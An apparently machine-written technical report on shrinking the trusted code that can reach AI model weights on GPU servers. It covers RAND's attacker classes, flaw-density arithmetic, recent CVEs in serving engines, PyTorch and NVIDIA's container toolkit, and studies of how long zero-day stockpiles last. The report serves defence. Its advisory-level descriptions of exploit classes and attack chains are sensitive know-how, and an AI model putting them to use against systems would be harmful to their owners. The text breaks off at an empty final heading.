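# Shrinking the trusted code of machine learning systems to withstand state zero-day exploits

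## What is trusted code, and why does its size matter against a state attacker?

A system's trusted code base, also called its trusted computing base, is all the code, together with the hardware it relies on, whose failure could break a stated security property. For a company that trains or serves a large AI model, one such property is the confidentiality of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a nonprofit American research organisation, focuses on weights because a few terabytes of data hold the result of everything spent on training. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra, whereas a thief would pay only to run the finished model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). In the interview *Sella Nevo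 on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, adds that a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away any built-in safeguards.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network cable, because a thief who copies the data can't read it without the key. It does not help during computation. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still far too slow for models of this size, so a server has to decrypt the weights and hold them in GPU memory for as long as the model runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against states, calls for tamper protection around accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation. The trusted code for the weights includes any software that can read this memory or could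 take control of a program that can, even if its makers never thought of it as security software.

Code is "trusted" if the system's security depends on it, regardless of the code's quality. A hastily written driver with full access to GPU memory is trusted code, but carefully auditing a web page on another machine does not make it trusted.

### Attack surface, partitions and chains

The attack surface is the set of interfaces that an attacker can reach. Shrinking it can leave the trusted code base unchanged, and vice versa. Suppose a server runs a model and also offers twenty network services for tasks such as logging in, copying files and reporting faults. An engineer adds a firewall that blocks all of them except one, which accepts and returns text. An outside attacker can now reach one interface instead of twenty, but the operating system can still read all of main memory, the GPU driver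 still controls the GPU, and the code of both is unchanged. An attacker who takes over the remaining service through a flaw in it can then attack that operating system and driver from inside the server.

RAND therefore calls for any code that touches weights to have a minimal attack surface and to use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. To explain why a smaller surface matters, it quotes the vulnerability researcher Mark Dowd, who said of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail."

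A partition is a section of a machine that has its own memory and can exchange data with other partitions only through flows the designers have permitted. If the engineer puts the text service in one partition and keeps the weights, with the code that computes on them, in another, an attacker who takes over the service still needs another flaw, either in the mechanism that separates the partitions or in the code on the far side that reads the service's requests. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits used to cross several barriers. Nevo describes the usual stages as getting into a network, moving sideways through it, overcoming the encryption or the device that guards the weights, and staying undetected. Each stage may use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the maker and to defenders. No patch exists for such a flaw, so a fully updated server is as exposed to it as an outdated one.

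### The state attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 operation is the work of an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. An OC4 operation is roughly the work of 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, who have a year, up to $10 million, vast infrastructure and the resources of a state. The leading cyber nations can mount more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most. Each involves about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with up to $1 billion. They also have legal cover, the means to intercept communications, and access that the state has built up over decades.

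Security Level 5 (SL5) is the level of defence meant to withstand OC5 attackers. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations, which does not guarantee that it would stop them all. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues assume the same attacker in their March 2026 draft, and the task force behind the draft wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

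To estimate what each class can do, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of getting at weights and asked experts to score them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 for 20 to 40, 3 for 40 to 60, 4 for 60 to 80, and 5 for more than 80 per cent. Three of the 38 bear most directly on the size of trusted code:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
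| Finding a single zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A bulk supply of zero-days (in RAND's words, "direct access to zero-days at scale") | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Discovering existing flaws in machine learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

"At scale" means that a state receives unpatched flaws in bulk, for instance through a law that requires researchers to report them to the government. A strong criminal group, in class OC3, can probably find its own zero-day but mostly lacks this bulk supply. The score on the bulk-supply row doubles from OC3 to OC4.

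The scores are rounded expert judgements, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 experts. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some answered in ranges or words. RAND singles out bulk access to zero-days as one of two items on which opinions varied widely. The scores also assume a victim with no more than ordinary commercial security, and count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. The 5 for OC5 therefore doesn't estimate how often such an attacker would get the weights out of a hardened server. The experts disagreed sharply on that question. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3, its level against criminal syndicates and insiders, would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

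RAND scores bulk access separately because an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different problem from an attacker with two. Monitoring software and a few lines of defense may stop the attacker with two, but the attacker with 50 has enough to use some against the monitoring itself.

### A model of flaws and code size

A flaw is usable if an attacker who reaches the code could turn it into a breach of the stated property. If the trusted code has *S* lines and usable flaws occur at an average density of *d* per line, the expected number of usable flaws is *d* × *S*. If every line independently has the same small chance *d* of containing a usable flaw, the chance that the code contains none is (1 − *d*)<sup>*S*</sup>, which for small *d* is almost exactly exp(−*dS*).

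The table assumes one usable flaw per 100,000 lines of code, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not an observed rate. The last column is for a system with two separate barriers, each of the size given.

| Lines of code | Expected usable flaws | Chance of none | Chance that two independent barriers of this size both have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | practically 100% |
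| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01% |

Cutting code gives little protection until the expected number of flaws, *dS*, falls to about one, but protection grows quickly as *dS* falls further. Going from ten million lines to one million removes 90 expected flaws but leaves ten, any one of which is enough for an attacker. Nevo applies the same kind of calculation to people. If a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that none of them does is a little over a third.

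An attacker can use only the flaws it knows of, and a state has the resources to find more of them. If an attacker knows a fraction *f* of the usable flaws, it holds *f* × *d* × *S* of them on average. In ten million lines with 100 usable flaws, an attacker who knows 2 per cent of them holds two on average and has about a 14 per cent chance of holding none. An attacker who knows half of them holds 50 and has almost no chance of holding none. In 10,000 lines at the same flaw density, the chances that these two attackers hold none are 99.8 and 95 per cent. A large trusted code base can therefore be tolerable against a weak opponent but indefensible against a strong one, while a very small one is fairly safe against both. Defenders can rarely estimate *f* for a state, which is a good reason to work on reducing *d* and *S*.

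### What a second barrier adds

An attacker needs only one flaw to break a single barrier, so the sizes of its components add up. If the attacker must break several barriers in turn, the probabilities of a usable flaw in each one multiply. A single barrier of 20,000 lines has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one usable flaw. If engineers can arrange those lines as two barriers of 10,000, each able to protect the weights alone, the attacker needs a flaw in both, and the chance falls to 0.9 per cent.

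Adding barriers gives little protection when each one is almost certain to fail. Two barriers of ten million lines each force an attacker to use two exploits instead of one, which is a burden for an OC2 attacker but a small one for an OC5 attacker with a stock of exploits. Under RAND's benchmarks, a system needs two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold even after all the others have failed. At 100,000 lines per layer, the chance that every layer has a usable flaw is 40 per cent with two layers, 16 per cent with four and under 3 per cent with eight. On this arithmetic, eight layers of a million lines each still leave that chance above 99.9 per cent.

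Truly independent barriers are also hard to build. Two containers (packages of software that one operating system keeps apart) are not independent, because a single flaw in the operating system opens both. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one flaw defeats both of the 10,000-line barriers above, the attacker's chance of getting through roughly doubles, from 0.9 to 1.9 per cent.

### Weak points of the model

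The density of flaws varies between codebases. Nevo calls machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", and points to GPU firmware that usually goes unaudited and to training software with sprawling dependencies, some of whose own documentation warns against use in secure settings. RAND also expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review. Even code that has been scrutinized for years has flaws. OpenSSL, a leading implementation of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in the nine years for which RAND has severity ratings. A few thousand lines of obscure driver code could well hold more exploitable flaws than a much larger body of old, well-read code, so comparing line counts is fair only between code of similar kind and history.

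Flaws also cluster, because a programmer who misunderstands an interface tends to repeat the mistake wherever the interface appears, and other programmers copy the faulty code. RAND gives the example of attacks on encryption protocols that came back for years in slightly altered form after each repair. Clustering makes a single component slightly more likely to have no flaws, because the same average number of flaws is concentrated in fewer components. But it weakens a chain of barriers, since an attacker who understands a mistake in one barrier may find it again in the next. Multiplying the probabilities of breaching each barrier then underestimates the chance of breaching them all.

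Counting all privileged code also overstates the danger, because an attacker can't use a flaw in a function they can't cause to run, but counting only the code that faces the network understates it, probably by more. An attacker's position changes during an attack, so code that is out of reach from the internet may be one call away from a service they have already taken over. A faulty device that writes directly to main memory can also corrupt software without calling it.

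The number of lines of trusted code also does not measure the risk from hardware faults, stolen passwords or bribed employees. RAND warns that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for gaps in another.

The main result still holds that trusted code has to be very small, or very nearly free of usable flaws, before an attacker with many exploits is likely to find no way in. Engineers can remove code, which lowers *S*. They can prove code correct, which brings *d* close to zero for the properties the proof covers, under its assumptions. They can rewrite code in languages that rule out whole classes of error, which lowers *d*, but not to zero. They can also isolate code from the weights behind a barrier small enough to withstand attack, so that the isolated code's flaws no longer count towards the sum. The draft SL5 standard takes this last approach by admitting only the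 minimum of software to the enclaves where weights are in use.

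## How much code can reach the weights on an ordinary GPU server?

An ordinary GPU server runs code from many makers before it answers its first request, and most of that code could read the weights. To show where each piece is involved, we follow one model on a Linux server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, from its encrypted files to its first answer.

### From encrypted file to first answer

When the server powers on, boot firmware on the mainboard sets up the processors and memory and loads the operating system. The baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the same board, runs at all times so that staff can restart and repair the server remotely. If the owner rents the server out as virtual machines, a hypervisor isolates them from each other. Linux has a hypervisor, KVM, built into its kernel.

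The kernel then loads the GPU driver. The kernel part of NVIDIA's driver has five modules. One controls the GPU, one manages memory that the CPU and GPU share, and one lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly. The other two drive displays, which few such servers have. The driver also sends the GPU its firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces this step on NVIDIA's H100. A security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, then starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initializes the GPU and then manages its resources.

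Orchestration software now assigns the model to this server. Kubernetes and Slurm are widely used schedulers, and Ray spreads a Python program over many machines. On the server, a container runtime starts the container that holds the serving software. A container can't normally use a GPU, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the GPU's device files and driver libraries as the container starts.

A serving engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, runs inside the container. It accepts requests, groups them and runs the model on them. It also fetches the key and decrypts the weight files into the server's main memory, where the weights first exist in plaintext. If the company relies on disk encryption instead, the kernel decrypts the files and the plaintext also passes through the kernel's memory. Most engines build on PyTorch, a framework for writing and running neural networks. PyTorch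 arranges the weights into arrays and calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs. The CUDA user-mode driver, a library that runs inside the engine's process, reserves GPU memory and starts copying the weights into it. The weights stay there in plaintext while the model runs.

To answer a request, the engine launches a long series of GPU programs that read the weights. Many come ready-made from two NVIDIA libraries, cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural network operations. Compilers on the server produce others, and one compiler inside the driver translates portable GPU code into instructions for the installed GPU.

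### The size of each layer

Lines of code are the natural measure where the source is open, but the count depends on the tool. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, a blog post by sk, compares four counting tools on a development version of Linux from the end of June 2026. Counting every line in every file gave 43.2 million. The three tools that leave out comments and blank lines gave between 30.5 and 32.5 million, and the lowest of these counts missed most of the files that describe hardware layouts. The table uses 32.4 million, which still overstates how much logic the kernel contains. Header files, which mostly hold definitions, make up a quarter of those lines but only 2.5 per cent of the branch points that one of the tools counted.

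For closed software, only file sizes are available. The Liquorix and SunSITE.dk package indexes list the installed sizes of the CUDA user-mode driver and the GPU firmware, and Debian's *libnvidia-ptxjitcompiler1* page lists the installed size of the compiler inside the driver. PyPI's pages for *nvidia-cuda-runtime*, *nvidia-cublas* and *nvidia-cudnn-cu13* list the sizes of compressed downloads, which are smaller than the installed files. The figures for NVIDIA's kernel driver date from 2022, when the company first published its source. The blog threedots.ovh measured the compiled files, and an unsigned post, *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*, gives a count of over 935,000 lines of source, which is best treated as a rough figure.

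| Layer | Version | Size | What the size measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, with KVM and all drivers | 7.2-rc1, June 2026 | 32.4 million lines | Code without comments or blanks |
| AMD's GPU driver, part of the line above | 7.2-rc1, June 2026 | 6.35 million lines | Source |
| NVIDIA kernel driver, open version | 2022 | about 935,000 lines | Source |
| The same, main module | 515, 2022 | 6.3 MB | Compiled file |
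| NVIDIA kernel driver, closed version, main module | 515, 2022 | 44 MB | Compiled file |
| NVIDIA GPU firmware | 515, 2022 | 39 MB | Single file |
| NVIDIA GPU firmware | 580.142 | 106 MB | Installed package |
| CUDA user-mode driver | 580.178.04 | 96 MB | Installed package |
| Compiler inside the driver | 550.163.01 | 28 MB | Installed package |
| CUDA runtime | 13.2.51 | 2.3 MB | Compressed download |
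| cuBLAS | 13.4.1.1 | 405 MB | Compressed download |
| cuDNN | 9.25.1.1 | 504 MB | Compressed download |

File sizes can't be converted into lines of code, because files contain data as well as machine code. In the 2022 firmware file, the main block of machine code takes up about a quarter of the space and a single block of data takes up most of the rest. Packaging also affects size. NVIDIA's *Index of /compute/cublas/redist/libcublas/linux-x86_64* lists an archive of nearly the same cuBLAS version, dated April 2026, at 771 MB, almost twice the size of the PyPI download.

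The rows for NVIDIA's kernel driver also show that code removed from one layer can end up in another. The open driver's main module is one seventh the size of the closed driver's. But the open driver works only with GPUs that have a GSP, because firmware on the GSP does much of what the closed driver did on the host. A note in Linux's firmware collection, quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describes the same split. The open module and the firmware file total 45 MB, about the size of the closed module, though the match is partly coincidence because the closed module also contains other firmware and code for older GPUs. The move took tens of megabytes out of the host kernel, but they remain part of the trusted code for the weights because the firmware manages the GPU that holds the weights.

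The table omits boot firmware and the management controller's software because they differ between mainboards and are mostly closed source. PyTorch, the serving engines, the container runtime and the orchestration software are open source, but each brings in many other projects, and its line count depends mostly on how many of those are included. The AI company's own code adds to the total. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines. That figure is based on an article about the single repository that holds most of Google's code, so it is not an estimate of how much code runs on one server.

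### How much of it runs

A server never runs all of this code. In Earth News Trending's *Don't panic! It's only 60 Linux CVE security bulletins a week* (2024), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said that his laptop used about 1.5 million of the kernel's 38 million lines, and a phone about 4 million. Most of the rest is drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the 6.35 million lines of AMD's driver stay on the disk. NVIDIA's GPU firmware also comes in separate files for different chip generations, according to its *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, so a server with one type of GPU loads only part of the 106 MB package.

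The same holds for the machine learning libraries. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) describes a tool that removes library code a given workload never uses. Across four machine learning frameworks with more than 300 shared libraries between them, the tool removed up to 75 per cent of the GPU code, up to 72 per cent of the CPU code, and up to 55 per cent of total file size. Libraries usually contain each GPU program compiled for several GPU generations, and a server needs only one of the versions. These are the best cases, and some libraries shrank much less. The results also depend on the workload, because a serving engine that starts to accept images may need code that a text-only test never used.

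Unused code is less dangerous than running code but not always harmless. Linux can load some driver modules automatically when a program asks for a feature they provide, so an attacker with a foothold on the server may be able to get an unused module loaded into the kernel. Deleting the module from the disk prevents this. A fair estimate of an unmodified server's trusted code therefore lies somewhere between the amount loaded and the amount installed.

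Even the lower estimate includes a few million lines of running kernel and several hundred thousand lines of GPU driver, without counting any closed libraries. At the earlier illustrative density of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, the 935,000 lines of NVIDIA's open driver alone would contain about nine flaws, and the chance of it containing none would be under 0.01 per cent. Much of that source probably consists of definitions, like the kernel's headers, so the true number could be well below nine and still give an attacker more than one flaw to choose from.

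### Which layers need the weights

The layers differ in how they come into contact with the weights, and some have no reason to touch them at all.

| Contact with the weights | Layers |
|---|---|
| Read them directly | Serving engine, PyTorch, CUDA user-mode driver, GPU programs from cuBLAS, cuDNN and the compilers |
| Could obtain them through privilege | Boot firmware, management controller, host kernel, hypervisor, NVIDIA kernel driver, GPU firmware, container runtime and NVIDIA Container Toolkit |
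| Need no access to do their job | Kubernetes, Slurm and Ray, monitoring tools, compilers, display modules, unused libraries and Python packages |

On an ordinary server, code that doesn't need the weights can usually reach them anyway. The compiler inside the CUDA driver has no use for the weights, but it runs in the same process as the serving engine and can read everything the engine can. The Kubernetes agent on each server usually runs with full administrator rights and can start a container there with any permissions. A Python package that the engine imports only to format log messages shares the engine's memory. The code in the last row of the table is therefore trusted too, but unlike the code in the other rows, engineers can move it behind a barrier or delete it without changing what the model computes.

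Confidential computing, which isolates a virtual machine and its GPU from the host, moves several layers out of the second row. Gu and colleagues stress that the operating system inside the protected virtual machine stays trusted, because it holds all the code and data before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration.

### Documented flaws

Public advisories from 2024 to 2026 record serious flaws in every kind of layer. The table lists a selection, with severity on the industry's CVSS scale, where 10 is the worst and 9 or more is critical. The first column gives each flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

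| Component | Class of flaw | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-32444 | Unsafe deserialization | 10.0 | 0.8.5 |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | Unsafe deserialization | 8.8 | 0.18.2 |
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | Code execution while loading a checkpoint | 9.3 | 2.6.0 |
| PyTorch, CVE-2026-24747 | Memory corruption while loading a checkpoint | 8.8 | 2.10.0 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | Race between a check and its use | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
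| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | The same, after an incomplete fix | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Untrusted search path during container start | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| NVIDIA Linux driver, CVE-2025-23280 | Use of memory after its release | 7.0 | 580.95.05 |
| NVIDIA Linux driver, CVE-2025-23282 | Race condition | 7.0 | 580.95.05 |

The first four flaws are related, and all are in software that reads the weights directly. Deserialization means turning a stream of bytes back into the objects a program works with. Python's standard format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that Python executes as it loads the data, so a program that loads an attacker's pickle runs the attacker's code. The vLLM flaw was in an optional link to Mooncake, a system that moves intermediate results between servers. The link accepted pickled data over an unprotected network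 connection, and installations without it were not exposed. TensorRT-LLM had a similar weakness in the channel between its own processes, which an attacker could reach only from the same server. *ShadowMQ* (Oligo Security, 2025) traced the pattern through vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Meta's Llama Stack, and found that developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another. Two different engines used as separate barriers would therefore have been less independent than they seemed.

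PyTorch's checkpoint files, in which developers save a model's weights, also use pickle by default. PyTorch added a restricted mode meant to accept only plain data. Even in that mode, the 2025 flaw let a crafted file run code, and the 2026 flaw let one corrupt memory. Both flaws require the victim to load a file that the attacker has made or altered. A server that loads only the company's own weights and checks a signature first is barely exposed. Research clusters are more exposed because their staff routinely download other people's models.

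An attacker who takes over the serving engine can read the weights without another exploit and only needs a way to get them out. Flaws in the privileged layers matter most to an attacker who starts elsewhere on the machine, such as in another container. The three container toolkit flaws in the table, all found by the cloud security company Wiz, are good examples. Each let someone who could get a crafted container image to run on a server break out of the container and take control of the host, and the second bypassed NVIDIA's fix for the first. Such flaws are most dangerous where several customers or teams share GPUs. On a server reserved for one model, the attacker would first have to slip a bad image into the company's own supply of images.

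NVIDIA published the two driver flaws in its October 2025 bulletin and patched older driver branches at the same time. Either flaw could give an ordinary user higher privileges. Their score of 7.0 is lower partly because the attacker must already be running code on the server, but an attacker using a chain of exploits would be doing so by the second step.

TechSpot, citing a chart by Kroah-Hartman, reports that developers recorded about 500 vulnerabilities per Linux kernel release up to version 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0, and over 1,500 in version 7.2. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts the 7.2 figure in the same chart at nearly 2,000, and notes that people are finding more flaws, which does not mean that the kernel contains more. If flaws occurred evenly across the code, a host that used 4 million of the kernel's 38 million lines would run about 160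 of the 1,500. Only a small part of those would help an attacker steal weights, because the kernel's developers catalogue almost any bug that might affect security. The hypervisor inside the kernel has also had serious flaws. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* page includes a news item on one of them, PwnEscape, which lets code in a virtual machine break out to the host.

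The best evidence on code that needs no access to the weights comes from *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022). The paper took 15 machine learning containers, removed the files each one's task never used, confirmed that the smaller versions still worked, and compared the known vulnerabilities in both. Unused code accounted for between 66 and 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities. The containers are four years old, and many of those vulnerabilities would have been hard to reach because the code never ran. But an engineer can remove them by deleting files, which takes far less work than repairing the remaining code or proving it correct.

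### Why the stack grew

The kernel grows mainly because of new hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) puts the kernel's source at twice its 2015 size, with around 400,000 more lines every two months. According to sk, version 7.2 added about 563,000 lines, mostly in device drivers. Developers also delete old code, and version 7.1 dropped more than 140,000 lines that supported obsolete equipment, but they add more code for new hardware than they delete. AMD's GPU driver is large partly because each generation of chips comes with long, mostly machine-generated files that list its registers, the control switches that software uses to operate the hardware.

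NVIDIA's software has grown too. The installed package of the CUDA user-mode driver takes up 29 MB in version 550.142, as listed by HardenedBSD, and 96 MB in version 580.178.04. Compatibility adds to this growth. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA built its confidential computing features on top of existing components so that customers' programs would run unchanged. Data now travels between processor and GPU along several paths, each with its own format and protection.

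Much of the libraries' size comes from optimizing for speed. The fastest way to multiply two matrices depends on their size, the number format and the GPU, so cuBLAS and cuDNN contain many specialized programs and choose among them at run time. A company that serves one model on one type of GPU uses a small fraction of these programs but installs all of them.

Researchers want to try new model designs without waiting for approval, so PyTorch supports thousands of operations and lets users add their own in Python. Pickle became the checkpoint format for the same reason, since it can save almost any object a researcher creates. Each Python package may require others, and a single install command fetches them all without anyone on the team having to decide whether to trust them.

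This growth mostly burdens the people who must defend the servers, while those who add the code see mainly its benefits. Libraries do shrink when their size becomes a problem for their makers. NVIDIA cut cuML, its library for classical machine learning, from about 690 MB to 490 MB because PyPI, the main public Python package repository, would not host the larger file.

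## How long do stockpiled zero-days last, and what does AI bug-finding change?

How many zero-days a state holds depends on how fast it finds or buys them and how long each stays secret. No state publishes either figure. RAND studied the closest substitute, the collection of a private group that supplies governments, seven years before its report on model weights.

### One private stockpile

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed 207 exploits gathered between 2002 and 2016 by a group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection probably resembles part of a capable state's stockpile.

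Three analysts reviewed the code and notes for each exploit and recorded when the group had found the flaw and when the exploit first worked reliably. They then searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web for signs that an outsider had also found the flaw. An exploit counted as dead once anyone had described its flaw in public, even if they took it for an ordinary bug. By March 2016, 40 per cent of the exploits were dead and 38 per cent alive. The rest had an uncertain status, or worked only on old versions because the maker had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw.

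Averaging only the dead exploits would underestimate how long exploits last, because many others were still alive when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to trials that end while some patients are still living. Only 127 exploits had the dates and status this required. They estimated that half of such exploits survive for 5.07 years, a quarter die within 1.51 years and a quarter last more than 9.53. To estimate the mean, they had to assume how long the survivors would last. They used an exponential curve, which gives an exploit the same chance of dying each year whatever its age, and got a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. The curve fits old exploits better than young ones. With this mean, it predicts that a quarter of exploits die within two years, about half a year longer than it actually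 took.

No feature of an exploit reliably predicted a long life. Linux exploits had a mean life of 8.6 years and Windows exploits 6.4, but there were so few deaths in each group that the difference could be due to chance. The survival curves for open and closed source code were nearly identical.

BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. They finished 71 per cent within a month, though the slowest took 955 days. These times exclude finding the flaw, which usually takes longer. The collection also included seven exploits for antivirus products, five of which were still alive. It had five more for hypervisors or virtual machines, and outsiders had killed only one of those. Ablon and Bogart advise defenders to isolate systems physically and not to rely on hypervisors. However, five exploits are weak evidence about hypervisors in general, and they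 provide no evidence about very small ones.

All of this rests on one source. The group held back 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations, and these were presumably recent and alive, so the true lifetimes may be longer. Some of the exploits counted as living may be dead, because a maker can fix a flaw without telling anyone. The lifetimes also depend on the group's skill. Of the nine exploits it bought from outsiders, the ones that died had lasted only 1.4 years on average. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown of Exodus, a company that sells zero-days, who objected that the average life was closer to one year and the maximum three. Nobody has published a comparable study of exploits found since 2016.

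### Two estimates of rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart also asked how often outsiders find a flaw that a private group already holds. This rediscovery rate means little without a stated period, because it depends on how often the owner is assumed to clear out dead exploits. The median share that had died was 5.76 per cent with a yearly clear-out and 0.87 per cent with one every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, it was 40 per cent.

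For *Taking Stock*, a Harvard paper, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected public records of serious flaws reported to the makers of four programs and counted how many had been reported independently by at least two parties.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With a second report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
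| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The paper's first version, as summarized in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 per cent within a year. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Critics then pointed out that many "duplicates" in the Chrome data came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. The revised version uses records rechecked by hand and drops the estimate about government secrets.

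The corrected rate is still about twice RAND's, mainly because the two studies followed different kinds of flaw. Herr and colleagues began with flaws that someone had chosen to report, in popular programs where many people hunt with similar tools, and such flaws are more likely to be easy to find. Consistent with this, figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for bug reports, showed that second reports were least common for the most severe flaws. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could keep, so they had reason to search where others didn't.

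The studies also cover different time periods. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived between the first report and the patch, because few people report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. Records also miss some rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Both problems lower the Harvard figure, so a complete count would widen the gap with RAND.

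For a company guarding weights, the RAND measure is closer to the right one, since it starts from flaws in private hands. But it compares a private group with the public, which Ablon and Bogart call a weak stand-in for the overlap between two states. The Harvard paper includes some evidence from a real state stock. Of five serious flaws in a 2017 leak of tools from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, someone else had already found one. The paper warns against reading much into this, because nobody knows what share of the stock leaked.

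### What a stock loses in a year

If exploits stop working at a constant rate and last *L* years on average, a stockpile loses a share 1 − exp(−*t*/*L*) of them in *t* years. It loses 13.5 per cent in the first year with RAND's mean of 6.9 years, and 63 per cent with a mean of one year, which is close to Brown's estimate.

The survival model's annual loss of 13.5 per cent is more than double the 5.76 per cent above, although both come from the same exploits. The survival analysis left out exploits of uncertain status and those disabled by code rewrites, while the yearly calculation kept them in the total and reported the median year instead of the average. A constant loss of 5.76 per cent a year would imply a mean life of about 17 years. The table uses the survival model for a state with 50 exploits.

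| Mean life | Left after one year | New exploits needed each year to keep 50 | Chance that a chain of three still works after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 43 | 7 | 65% |
| 3 years | 36 | 17 | 37% |
| 1 year | 18 | 50 | 5% |

Shorter exploit lifetimes affect chains most, because a chain fails as soon as one of its exploits stops working. (The last column assumes that exploits fail independently and that the attacker has no spares.) They matter less to an attacker with a large stock. Even finding 50 new exploits a year would require only one from every 20 experts in an OC5 operation, whatever the exploits' market price. A short mean lifetime would therefore force such an attacker to keep finding exploits but would not disarm it, while a smaller group that had bought three exploits could have nothing usable within months.

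### Zero-days caught in use

The other public evidence on zero-days comes from detected attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before the maker released a patch. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90, and enterprise products for a record 43, about half of which were in security and networking equipment. Browsers' share fell below a tenth, which Google attributes partly to better defenses and partly to attackers hiding better.

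All 90 flaws now have patches, so the count covers exploits that their owners have lost and can't show how many they still hold. Google also believes that its figure of 14 flaws in edge devices, such as routers and security appliances, is too low, because most of these devices cannot run monitoring software. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Google could attribute only 42 of the 90, linking 18 of those to companies that sell surveillance tools and at least ten to Chinese espionage groups. An attacker who uses an exploit once, against a single AI company, might never appear in such a count.

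Some of the cases are directly relevant to GPU servers. Charrier and colleagues describe attackers who exploited flaws in the user-mode GPU libraries of two phone chip makers to escape the browser sandbox that confines web pages. In one case, the attackers chained such a flaw with another in the kernel part of the GPU driver. NVIDIA's drivers are different, but they do the same job and are also split between user-mode libraries and a kernel part. Charrier and colleagues also describe a 2025 campaign, which they link to China, that stole intellectual property from technology companies. If the stolen material included source code, as Google thinks possible, it would help the intruders find new flaws in the victims' products.

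### What AI systems have found

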